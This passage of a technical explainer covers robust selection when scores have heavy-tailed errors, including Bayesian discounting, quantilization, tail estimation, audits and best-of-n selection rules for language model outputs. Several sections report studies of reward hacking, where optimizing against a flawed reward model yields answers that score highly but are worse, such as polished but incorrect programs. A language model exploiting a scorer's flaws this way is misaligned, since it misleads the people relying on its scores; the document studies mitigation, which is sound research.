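| Candidate | Posterior mean, normal error | Posterior mean, Student's t error | Worst posterior mean | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
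| Scored 8 | 4.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Maximizing the worst posterior mean selects the candidate that scored 4, while minimizing the largest regret (the shortfall from the better candidate) selects the one that scored 8. One argument for regret comes from *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), which notes that robust Bayes rules based on loss are sensitive to a constant term in the loss and uses a regret version to avoid this. But neither criterion takes into account that a score of 8 is about 5,600 times as probable under the Student's t error, so a chooser who refuses to state credences discards the strongest evidence they have.

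With a single prior, a rule chosen before seeing the score agrees with the best decision afterward. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that this is generally not true with a set of priors. In the worked example, if the heavy-tail credence can be anything from 0% to 10% and the loss is the squared error of the estimate, someone who sees a score of 8 and then guards against the worst credence in that range will estimate the true value at about 2.2.

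The best worst-case rule is to keep half of every score, so someone who chooses a rule in advance will estimate the value of a candidate that scores 8 at 4. If V is the true value and X is the error, the estimate misses by V − (V + X)/2 = (V − X)/2. The average squared miss is 0.5 for every error distribution with variance 1, and no rule can do better than 0.5 when the error is normal. The rule ignores the tail completely because the chooser considered only errors with a known variance.

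### Limiting the discount or capping the estimate

An older family of rules limits how far shrinkage can go. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, predicted the batting averages of 18 baseball players from their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. Ordinary shrinkage toward the group average cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, but it lowered the prediction for Roberto Clemente, a known star, as if his early average were mostly luck. Clemente had hit .400, the shrunken prediction was .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season.

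Their "limited translation" rule lets an estimate move at most a fixed distance from the observation. With a limit of 0.68 standard deviations, the prediction for Clemente became .351. In theory, this limit reduces the largest average squared error for any single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the sampling variance, and keeps 80% of the overall gain from shrinkage. These results are averages, and in this data the limit made the worst single error larger. Thurman Munson started at .178 and hit .316 afterwards, so his estimate needed to move further than the limit allowed.

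In the worked example, the rule halves scores up to 2k and subtracts a constant k from higher ones. With k = 1, a score of 8 becomes 7. This protects the chooser from underrating an exceptional candidate, but it is the wrong rule for a scorer that makes enormous errors.

The right protection is for the chooser to apply limited translation to the estimate of the error, rather than to the estimate of the true value, and subtract the result from the score. The estimate of the true value is then half the score, capped at k.

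| Rule | Estimate for a score of 4 | Estimate for a score of 8 | Average squared error if everything is normal | If the scoring error grows without limit | If the true value grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep half | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Limited translation, k = 1 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 0.53 | Unlimited | 2.00 |
| Cap at 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 2.00 | Unlimited |
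| Mixture with 5% heavy-tail credence | 1.97 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Unlimited |

*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) shows that the first rule's unlimited entries are a general weakness of models with a normal prior and normal errors.

When the error is normal, the mixture is almost as accurate as the normal formula, because the two differ only at scores that normal errors hardly ever produce. The mixture is least accurate for errors of around 5 or 6, which are large enough to mislead but too small to recognize. Its average squared error rises to about 5 for these errors, while the cap's never exceeds 2.

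Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, calculate how much such limits increase the average squared error as the protection grows. They let a given share of the true values come from any distribution and look for the rule that does best in the worst case. When true values and errors are both normal, the average squared error is 0.50 without protection and rises to 0.53 if the rule allows for a 5% share, 0.60 for 20% and 0.69 for 40%. The true values and errors have the same distribution here, so the same increases apply to the cap.

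They also test methods that assume a heavier-tailed error. In one simulation, the true values ranged evenly from 0 to 3, and a fifth of the errors came from a distribution three times as wide as the rest. A method that assumed normal errors had an average squared error of 1.00, compared with 0.63 for one that assumed Laplace errors. When the errors really were normal, the Laplace method was only slightly worse, at 0.48 against 0.44. The gap was larger, at 0.46 against 0.35, with a different set of true values, nine-tenths of them 0 and the rest 3. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, describes the same loss of efficiency in clean data and notes another drawback, that heavy-tailed models need numerical methods where normal ones have simple formulas.

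### Capping and ranking scores in AI systems

AI developers use caps when they train language models against a reward model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to transform the reward during reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn higher scores from a reward model. Without a transformation, the scores kept rising while the answers got worse. After one pass through the data, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's only 0.1% of the time, adjusted for length. Lower ceilings on the reward reduced the problem. The best method subtracted a reference answer's score from each answer's score and passed the difference through an S-shaped curve that flattens at 1, which raised that figure to 71%.

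Not every cap worked; clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave a win rate of 0%. This was probably because the limits could drift upward with the inflated scores, whereas the S-shaped curve was tied to a fixed reference. These results come from repeated training against a scorer, which exploits the scorer's flaws far more than a single choice does, so they offer little guidance on how high to set a cap for best-of-n.

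In a single choice, a cap mainly creates ties. Among a hundred candidates from the worked example, with normal errors, about eight will score above 2, where the cap of 1 applies, and the chooser has to pick among them some other way. A random pick from those eight has an average true value of 63 points, compared with 68 for the top scorer, so when the tail is light, capping and then picking at random loses about 5 points on average.

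Replacing scores with ranks or percentiles also removes extreme numbers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses percentiles to tune how strongly to select on a reward model. However, ranking alone keeps the top scorer first, so best-of-n still picks the same candidate. It also erases the difference between a winning score of 4 and a winning score of 8, which the mixture needs to distinguish a good candidate from a probable error.

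### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Quantilization picks a candidate at random from a top-scoring group, such as the top tenth, instead of trying to find the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, as a safer alternative to maximizing a flawed objective. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picking from the top tenth guarantees an expected harm at most ten times that of picking from the whole pool.

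If a scorer never underrates anything and overrates candidates by 2 points on average, it overrates the top tenth by at most 20 points on average. That worst case occurs when all the overrating is in the top tenth. The limit is the same whether the overrating comes from many moderate errors or one huge error, so it holds for any tail with a finite mean.

Suppose such a scorer gives normally distributed scores with mean 52 and standard deviation 14.

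| Pick at random from | Average score | Most that overrating can account for | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 52 | 2 | 50 |
| The top half | 63 | 4 | 59 |
| The top fifth | 72 | 10 | 62 |
| The top tenth | 77 | 20 | 57 |
| The top hundredth | 89 | 200 | −111 |

Of these, the top fifth has the best guarantee. Being more selective adds a few points to the average score but multiplies the possible damage.

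*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that receive false rewards in some states. If false rewards are rare, an agent that picks at random among the high-reward states does nearly as well as possible, while a standard reward-maximizing agent can do almost as badly as possible. For example, if 1% of the scores in a pool are badly inflated, someone who picks at random from the top tenth gets an inflated candidate at most 10% of the time, while someone who always takes the top scorer may get one every time.

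When the tail is light, picking at random from the top ten loses about as much true value as the cap does. With a hundred candidates and normal errors, a random pick from the top ten has an average true value of about 62 points, compared with 68 for the top scorer.

The guarantee also depends on the scorer never underrating candidates. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends it to scorers that underrate by a limited amount. If the scorer in the table could underrate candidates by up to 5 points, the top fifth could be overrated by 30 points on average, offset by underrating in the rest of the pool. The guarantee would then fall from 62 to 42.

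Carey then proves that other rules are best under other assumptions. If overrating is limited but underrating is not, the best guarantee comes from either taking the top scorer or picking from the whole pool, never from anything in between. If neither is limited, only picking from the whole pool gives any guarantee. Strictly, this last case includes the normal and Student's t errors in the worked example. Someone who uses a worst-case rule to avoid stating credences must still decide which errors are possible, and that decision can determine the rule.

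Carey's experiments gave mixed results. In three simulated tasks with a flawed reward, agents imitated either all the human demonstrations or only those with the highest rewards. The selective imitators did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward. But they clearly outperformed agents that imitated every demonstration in only one task, a hopping robot, and only when they imitated the top 1%. In a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, selective imitation did somewhat worse than imitating everything.

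A gentler form of random choice picks higher-scoring candidates more often without always taking the highest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per choice. The improvement was modest, and no single degree of randomness was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations across all types of scoring error.

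## How far data can reveal the error tail

It is hard to tell from the tail of the scores how heavy the error tail is, because excellent candidates and large errors produce high scores that look the same.

Suppose that in one pool of proposals the true values are normal and the errors follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, both with a standard deviation of 10. In a second pool, the true values follow the t distribution and the errors are normal. Each score is the sum of a true value and an error, so both pools produce the same distribution of scores. But a proposal that scores 110 has a posterior mean of 58 in the pool with heavy-tailed errors and 102 in the pool with heavy-tailed true values. The chooser therefore can't tell from the scores alone, however many there are, whether to deduct 52 points or 8.

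*Empirical Bayes mean estimation with nonparametric errors via order statistic regression* (Ignatiadis, Saha and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same problem arises when the true values and the errors are both normal. The scores then reveal only the sum of the two variances. If that sum is 200, a score of 86 has a posterior mean of 82 if errors account for a tenth of it, 68 if they account for half, and 54 if they account for nine-tenths.

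When a candidate can only be right or wrong, extreme scores can't come from extreme quality, so the scores might be more informative about the error tail. Gui and colleagues tested three warning signs in that setting, using 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. For each of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, they used half the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to check whether the limit improved accuracy. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests in total, and the limit clearly helped in nine. The table shows how well each sign predicted those nine. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the limit helped looks riskier than a randomly chosen case where it didn't, so 0.5 is chance.

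| Warning sign | Needs true values? | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low average true value among the top scores | Yes | 0.983 | 0.954–0.998 |
| Low rank accuracy | Yes | 0.972 | 0.927–0.995 |
| Wide spread of the top scores | No | 0.355 | 0.133–0.589 |

The spread of the scores predicted whether selection would fail no better than chance. Selection fails in these tasks when wrong answers are overrepresented among the top scores, which depends on how the scores of right and wrong answers compare. The spread is calculated from all the scores together, so it doesn't separate the two groups.

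Rank accuracy, or how often the scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one, did about as well as the average true value at the top. The reward models that failed at the top were poor everywhere, with rank accuracies between 0.39 and 0.54. But in one of the paper's simulations, where errors were largest on the worst candidates, a scorer with a rank accuracy of 0.83 still did worse with large n. Low rank accuracy is therefore a good reason to suspect a scorer, though high rank accuracy doesn't rule out failure at the top.

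### Estimating a tail index from scores

The standard tool for measuring a tail is the Hill estimator. Take the K largest values, x₁ to x_K, and the next one down, x_(K+1). Then

1 / tail index ≈ (1/K) × Σ ln(xᵢ / x_(K+1)).

The formula works because, with a power-law tail of index ν, the chance that a value above u also exceeds x is (u/x)^ν. If we divide each value above u by u and take the logarithm, the results therefore have an exponential distribution with mean 1/ν. The estimator averages these logarithms and takes the reciprocal. If the four largest values are 50, 40, 30 and 20, and u is 20, the logarithms for the top three average 0.67, so the estimated index is 1/0.67, or about 1.5.

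*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), whose selection method adapts to the Hill estimate, explains that a small K makes the estimate erratic, while a large K brings in ordinary values that don't follow the power law. The paper sets K to the square root of the number of candidates. The standard error of the average logarithm is its true value divided by √K. If the true index is 3, estimates mostly fall between 2.2 and 4.6 for a pool of 1,000 (K = 32), and between 1.7 and 12 for a pool of 50 (K = 7).

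Telling a power law from an exponential tail is harder still. The next table shows typical Hill estimates from 1,000 scoring errors, with approximate 95% ranges in brackets. The estimates are calculated as if the chooser could observe the errors directly.

| Error distribution | Estimate from the top 5% | Estimate from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace (no finite index) | 3.1 (2.4–4.3) | 4.8 (2.9–12.5) |
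| Student's t, tail index 3 | 2.5 (1.9–3.4) | 2.8 (1.7–7.4) |

For Laplace errors, the estimate keeps rising as the cutoff moves outward, while for Student's t errors it settles near 3. The ranges overlap too much to show this difference with 1,000 errors, but with 10,000 the top 1% would contain 100 errors and the ranges would separate. The difference matters because the posterior mean returns to the prior mean only under Student's t errors.

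Applying the estimator to scores adds two problems. First, the result depends on where the scale's zero is. If every value in the small example were 50 higher, the index would be 4.0 instead of 1.5, and a reward model trained on comparisons between answers has no natural zero. Second, the result changes if someone stretches or compresses the scale unevenly, for instance by taking logarithms, even though best-of-n would still pick the same candidate and that candidate would be just as good.

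Papers can also mean different things by a heavy tail. Hsu and colleagues rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and apply the estimator to 1/(1 − score), so a heavy tail in their sense means that many candidates score close to the maximum, not that the scorer makes enormous errors. Their estimates also varied widely across 500 prompts, so an estimate from one prompt is a poor guide to the next.

If scoring errors are independent of true values, the upper tail of the scores is at least as heavy as the upper tail of the errors. Light-tailed scores are therefore evidence of light-tailed errors. Heavy-tailed scores could come from either heavy-tailed errors or heavy-tailed true values.

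### What researchers have measured in reward models

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied that inference to two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the chat model's texts were both close to normal. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, because they included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail and the Hill plot hovered around an index of 5 without clearly settling.

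Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched automatically for text that Starling would score highly. The highest score they found was 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chat model's texts, so the search found no enormous errors. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, and they don't rule out a heavy tail elsewhere.

Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true quality. In earlier experiments by other researchers, strong selection on a reward model lowered true quality, which can't happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments probably depended on true quality.

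Gui and colleagues tested the same Starling model on a code-writing task. The top-scoring eighth of programs were 16 percentage points less likely to be correct than the average program, the worst result among their 65 pairs. This is compatible with Starling's nearly normal scores on chat, because code and chat are different pools. But someone who had concluded from those scores that Starling was safe to select on would have been badly wrong about code.

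*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides more recent but indirect evidence. The researchers trained small reward models on preferences supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used the small models to select from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As the training data grew, the best achievable gain rose as it would for someone using noisy comparisons to choose among normally distributed values. This pattern explained 95% to 99% of the variation. It is weak evidence about error tails because each data point is the best gain over all the numbers of answers tried, so a decline at larger numbers wouldn't affect it. The researchers also treated the large reward model's scores as true values, including any errors in them.

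### Scoring each candidate more than once

If errors vary from one judgment to the next, scoring each candidate a second time can distinguish the two pools described at the start of this section. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the candidate's true value and leaves the difference between the two errors. The variance of these differences is twice the error variance, and the differences have a heavy tail if the errors do.

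The second score also gives the discount directly. Its error averages zero whatever the first score was, so

average second score, given the first = posterior mean, given the first.

Suppose the chooser takes many proposals that scored about 110 and scores them again. The new scores will average 80 if true values and errors are both normal, 58 if only the errors are heavy-tailed, and 102 if only the true values are heavy-tailed. The chooser can do this without specifying a prior or an error distribution.

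Ignatiadis and colleagues extend this to several scores per candidate in a method called Aurora:

1. Set aside one score for each candidate.
2. Sort the candidate's remaining scores from lowest to highest.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the set-aside score from the sorted ones.
4. Repeat with each score set aside in turn, and average the predictions.

Sorting keeps information that averaging loses. Scores of 60, 62 and 140 have the same mean as 87, 87 and 88, but the first set probably contains one large error and the second probably doesn't. The regression can estimate from the pool how much to trust a lone high score. Ignatiadis and colleagues prove that, with enough candidates, a simple nearest-neighbour regression is at least as accurate as the exact posterior mean based on one fewer score.

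The regression needs a very large pool to cover extreme scores. With Student's t errors, a pool of 1,000 contains about one candidate that scores above 110, so the regression has almost no data there. Scoring a much larger pool once and rescoring only its top candidates takes less scoring than rescoring the whole pool. Selecting candidates this way is valid because the equation holds at each value of the first score, however the chooser decides which first scores to follow up.

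The more serious limitation is that Aurora treats the average of endless rescoring as the true value, so any error that recurs every time counts as quality. Suppose half of the error variance in the points example is persistent, such as a judge's bias toward confident prose. The regression will then keep 75% of a score's excess over the mean when it should keep 50%, so a proposal that scores 86 will be valued at 77 instead of 68. In the extreme case, a reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so its two scores agree perfectly and the method applies no discount.

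To expose a persistent error, the chooser has to vary whatever causes it. New random tests are enough if a program's score depended on which tests were drawn, but exposing a judge's bias requires other judges, and they may share it. Gui and colleagues found that the wrong programs six reward models ranked near the top were longer and more polished than other wrong programs, and more often included documentation and ran without syntax errors. All six models showed this pattern, so a second model might well have repeated the first one's mistakes.

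### Labelling an audit set

An audit set, in which the true values are known, can expose persistent errors too. Gui and colleagues propose two ways to use one.

The first is a plot, for each score s, of the logarithm of the share of bad candidates that score above s. If these candidates are all equally bad, as wrong answers are, differences between their scores are due to error. The curve gets steadily steeper if the errors are normal, becomes a straight line if they are Laplace, and flattens out if they have a heavy tail. Its eventual slope estimates the limiting hazard slope λ, which determines the posterior mean at extreme scores. When true values are graded, the chooser can plot score minus true value instead. Gui and colleagues didn't make this plot for their 65 pairs because 32 responses per prompt were too few.

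The other is the tail statistic that did best in the comparison above:

tail statistic = average true value of the top-scoring fraction − average true value of all candidates.

A value of zero means a top-scoring candidate is worth no more than a random pick, and a negative value means it is worth less. The statistic doesn't require the errors to be independent of true value, and rescaling the scores doesn't affect it. It was negative in six of the 65 pairs, all on the code-writing task. The choice of fraction made little difference, as the AUC was 0.972 for the top sixteenth, 0.983 for the top eighth and 0.976 for the top quarter.

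An audit applies only to the combination of generator, scorer and input format that it tested. One reward model's top-scoring programs were 13 points more likely than average to be correct when a Llama model had written them, and 13 points less likely when Claude 3 Haiku had. For the other five failing reward models, the sign of this difference also depended on which model wrote the programs. In a separate test on mathematics problems, another reward model's top 1% of answers were 5 points better than average when the reward model was given the question and answer in the usual format, and 3 points worse when it was given only the answer.

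### What a thousand labelled candidates can show

In the earlier pool of programs, 30% are correct and the scoring error has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose someone labels 1,000 of these programs, picked at random, and finds 700 incorrect. The table shows how many of those 700 should score above each level.

| Score above | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, tail index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
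| 1 | 111 | 85 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 21 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | Under 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.7 |

The audit can easily distinguish normal errors from Laplace and Student's t errors. If five incorrect programs score above 3, the errors almost certainly aren't normal. But the upper tails of Laplace and Student's t errors look alike until a score of about 6, and even with Student's t errors there is about an even chance that no incorrect program scores that high. The counts above 1 differ between the two, but they reflect the shape of ordinary errors, and using them to choose between the tails assumes that the whole distribution has one of these exact forms.

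The tail statistic has the same difficulty. Among the ten top-scoring programs, the expected number of correct ones is 8.7 with normal errors, 6.4 with Laplace errors and 5.5 with Student's t errors. With only ten labels, the measured share of correct programs can easily be off by 30 percentage points. The chooser would learn little more than that the top 1% is probably better than average.

Labels are more informative when the chooser uses them on the highest-scoring programs. Suppose the chooser scores 10,000 programs and labels only the top 100, plus a random 100 to estimate the overall average. The top 100 should include about seven incorrect programs with scores above 6 if the errors follow the Student's t distribution, and fewer than one if they follow the Laplace. These 200 labels distinguish the two tails better than 1,000 random ones would. They also measure the share of correct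 programs in the top 1% to within about 10 percentage points.

### Errors too rare to appear in the data

Best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of the scores, so a flaw confined to a smaller fraction has little effect until n grows. Gui and colleagues give a precise limit. Suppose two scorers are equally informative except in the top fraction δ of scores. The average true values of their best-of-n picks can then differ by at most

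range of true values × [1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ].

For small δ this is roughly the range times nδ. If the flaw affects the top thousandth of scores and true values run from 0 to 1, the limits are:

| n | Largest possible effect on the winner's average true value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | Over 0.99 |

A team that has tested best-of-10 extensively may have seen no sign of a flaw that would ruin best-of-1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any pool size, some scorer performs almost exactly like a good one in pools up to that size, but its winners eventually become no better than random picks as the pool grows. When true values are bounded, this happens if the scorer's errors are mostly normal but occasionally come from a heavy-tailed distribution, and making those occasional errors rarer delays the decline without preventing it.

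The limit applies to scores, repeated scores and labels. Methods such as the Hill estimator fit a curve to the observed part of the tail and extend it, which assumes that the unobserved part follows the same curve. Combining prompts doesn't remove the limit unless the scorer makes the same kinds of errors on all of them. Labelling 20 candidates for each of 50 prompts can show precisely how best-of-20 performs, but it doesn't test best-of-1,000. Labelling 1,000 candidates for one prompt reveals more of the tail, but only for that prompt and with a lot of sampling error.

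Rare errors are also easy to miss by chance. If a scorer badly overrates one candidate in a thousand, an audit of 1,000 random candidates has a 37% chance of containing no such candidate. A new pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and an overrated candidate is likely to win. The audit would need about 3,000 candidates to have a 95% chance of including one.

A clean audit should therefore lower the credence in a heavy tail, but often not by enough to change the discount at extreme scores much. Suppose the chooser in the points example believes that errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, but gives 5% credence to the possibility that one candidate in a thousand gets an error drawn with a standard deviation of 50. An audit of 1,000 candidates finds no such error. Even if the audit would have recognized every such error, the credence falls only to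 about 2%. For a proposal that scores 130, the posterior mean rises only from 54 to 56, while the normal formula alone would give 90.

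## Choosing the number of samples and the selection rule in best-of-n

Someone who can check the true values of some scored candidates can choose n from the results, without first working out the error distribution. Everything depends on one curve. Let u be a candidate's position in the score ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at position u. A candidate's score fixes its position, so Q(u) is also its posterior mean. The average true value of the best-of-n pick is

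V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

The positions of randomly generated candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A candidate at position u wins if the other n − 1 all fall below it, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could win, so the winner's position has density n·u^(n−1), and V(n) is the average of Q over that density. V(n) depends only on the ranking of the scores, so stretching or compressing the score scale doesn't change it.

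The chance that the winner scores above the q quantile of the score distribution is 1 − qⁿ. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% of that distribution 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴).

| n | Winner from the top 10% | Winner from the top 1% | Winner from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 2% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 92% | 23% |
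| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

### When more samples make the result worse

An extra sample can only raise the winner's position in the ranking or leave it unchanged. If Q never falls as u rises, a higher position never means a lower expected true value, so adding samples can't reduce V(n).

Gui and colleagues show which part of Q matters at each n:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

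The extra candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The winner's position moves from below u to above u when the current winner is below u (probability uⁿ) and the new candidate is above it (probability 1 − u). The product of these probabilities is largest at u = n/(n + 1). Whether to go from 99 samples to 100 therefore depends mainly on how Q changes around the top 1% of scores. For large n, a lasting decline in the expected result requires Q to fall near the very top.

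Suppose a scorer ranks generated programs. In the bottom 90% of scores, 30% of the programs are correct. In the next 9%, 60% are correct, but in the top 1% only 20% are, because the scorer gives its highest scores to polished programs that don't work. Then

V(n) = 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.30 × 0.90ⁿ.

| n | Chance that the pick is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 22 | 49% |
| 64 | 41% |
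| 256 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 20% |

The best n is 22. Beyond about 115, best-of-n does worse than a random pick, although 99% of the ranking is sound.

When true values are bounded and errors are independent, the earlier theorem predicts an eventual downturn only if the errors have a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues simulated normal, Laplace and Student's t errors with n up to 512. Normal and Laplace errors never produced a downturn. Student's t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom all did, at each of the six levels of correlation tested between score and true value. A higher correlation moved the peak to a larger n and made the fall smaller, but didn't prevent it.

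With 10 degrees of freedom the results were borderline, and with 30 the curve was still rising at n = 512. In theory that curve must eventually fall, because the gain over a random pick shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν) for tail index ν. At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for an index of 2.5 and 0.81 for an index of 30. So if a curve rises all the way to 512, the tail is not very heavy, but it could still be moderately heavy.

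### Exponential weights

Capping n is the simplest way to put less trust in high scores. The alternatives keep n large but don't always pick the highest-scoring candidate. Each rule multiplies a candidate's chance of selection by some factor, compared with a random pick. If the scorer's worst errors affect a fraction p of candidates, the chance of picking one of them is at most p times the largest factor, which is n for best-of-n.

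Soft best-of-n generates n candidates with scores s₁ to sₙ and picks candidate i with probability

exp(λsᵢ) / Σ exp(λsⱼ).

At λ = 0 this is a random pick, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. These weights give the highest average score for a given KL divergence from random choice. KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another.

Suppose five proposals score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 110, and λ is 0.1 per point. The top proposal has a 93% chance of being selected. If its score were 150, the chance would be 99.9%. Exponential weights on raw scores therefore offer almost no protection against a single enormous error. They work better on percentiles, where the top proposal gets the same weight however large its error is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* converts scores to percentiles before choosing λ.

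The same paper offers Best-of-Poisson, a version with only one setting. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many candidates, and picks the one with the highest score. For percentile scores, the result is nearly identical to applying exponential weights to an unlimited pool, with a gap in KL divergence of at most 0.007.

### Linear weights

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a more conservative rule called InferenceTimePessimism. A candidate with score s gets the weight

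max(0, (s − c)/β),

where the chooser sets β, and c is the threshold that makes the average weight equal to 1. For the same five proposals and β = 10, the threshold is 70. The proposals scoring 80 and 110 get weights of 1 and 4, and so have a 20% and an 80% chance of selection. With β = 20 the threshold drops to 55, and the top proposal's chance falls to 55%.

The full procedure uses one batch of candidates to calculate c. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

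The linear rule requires scores between 0 and a known maximum R, so it can raise a candidate's chance of selection by a factor of at most about R/β, however many candidates are generated. With scores from 0 to 100 and β = 10, if one in 10,000 candidates has a particular flaw, the chance of selecting one of them is at most about 0.1%. Best-of-10,000 would select one 63% of the time if such candidates always scored highest. Exponential weights have no comparable limit. At λ = 0.1 per point, a candidate scoring 100 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one scoring 0, compared with about 10 times under the linear rule.

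β is hard to set. Huang and colleagues' best value is roughly ε/√C, where ε is the root-mean-square scoring error for ordinary candidates and C is the average factor by which an ideal rule would favour the candidates it picks. C is large when good candidates are rare. The chooser can estimate ε from a labelled sample, but C depends on how many excellent candidates the generator produces, which the chooser usually doesn't know.

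### Moving between exponential and linear weights

Best-of-Tails, from Hsu and colleagues, chooses between these two shapes separately for each prompt. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the weight is

[1 + (α − 1)s/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

Here a smaller λ favours high scores more, the opposite of its effect in soft best-of-n. The weights become exponential as α approaches 1 and are linear at α = 2. With λ = 0.1, a candidate with the maximum score gets 22,026 times the weight of a candidate with a score of 0 if the weights are exponential, 36 times if α = 1.5, and 11 times if the weights are linear.

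The method sets α from a Hill estimate κ of how the scores are spread near the maximum:

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

The constant κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts, so a typical prompt gets α = 1.5. Prompts with a higher κ get weights closer to linear.

A high κ means that many candidates score close to the maximum, not that the scorer makes enormous errors. A reliable scorer may rightly give most answers to an easy prompt close to full marks, and the method will then use its most cautious weights. Since κ depends only on the scores, two prompts with the same scores get the same weights, even if the top answers are right for one and wrong for the other.

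The chooser still has to set λ, and Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that the Hill estimate is erratic with fewer than about 50 candidates, that clusters of scores can distort it, and that the formula for α is a heuristic.

### Picking at random from the top

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrive at a rule that amounts to the quantilization described earlier. The rule generates n candidates, keeps the top 1/M by score, and picks one of those at random. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, the pick comes from the top 100. Selection makes any output at most M times as likely as it would be in a single draw, whatever n is, so generating more candidates doesn't increase the exposure to rare errors.

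The next table applies each rule to the pool of programs above, with each rule's setting tuned for that pool. The exponential and linear weights use percentiles, and every rule except best-of-n has an unlimited supply of candidates. The last column shows how the same settings perform if 90% of the top-scoring 1% of programs are correct instead of 20%.

| Rule | Chance of a pick from the top 1% | Correct if the top 1% is bad | Correct if the top 1% is good |
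|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | over 99.9% | 20% | 90% |
| Best-of-22 | 20% | 49% | 63% |
| Exponential weights, λ = 22 | 20% | 49% | 63% |
| Linear weights above the 89th percentile | 17% | 53% | 65% |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 10% | 56% | 63% |

The four cautious rules differ by at most seven points, but choosing any of them over best-of-1,000 raises or lowers the result by at least 25. Learning whether the top 1% is good therefore helps much more than refining the weights. The random pick does best in the bad case partly because the example's quality changes abruptly at the top tenth, which is exactly the rule's cutoff.

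### Lowering the scores of unusual candidates

The rules so far treat candidates with equal scores alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead penalizes each candidate according to how unusual it looks to the reward model:

adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error.

The prediction error comes from a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network reproduces it well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for unfamiliar ones, where the reward model is also more likely to be wrong. Training the network requires prompts, generated answers and access to the reward model's internals, but no true values. The chooser does need some true values to tune λ.

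The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to generate up to 512 answers for each prompt in GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). Each cell gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
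| Score minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring the score | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

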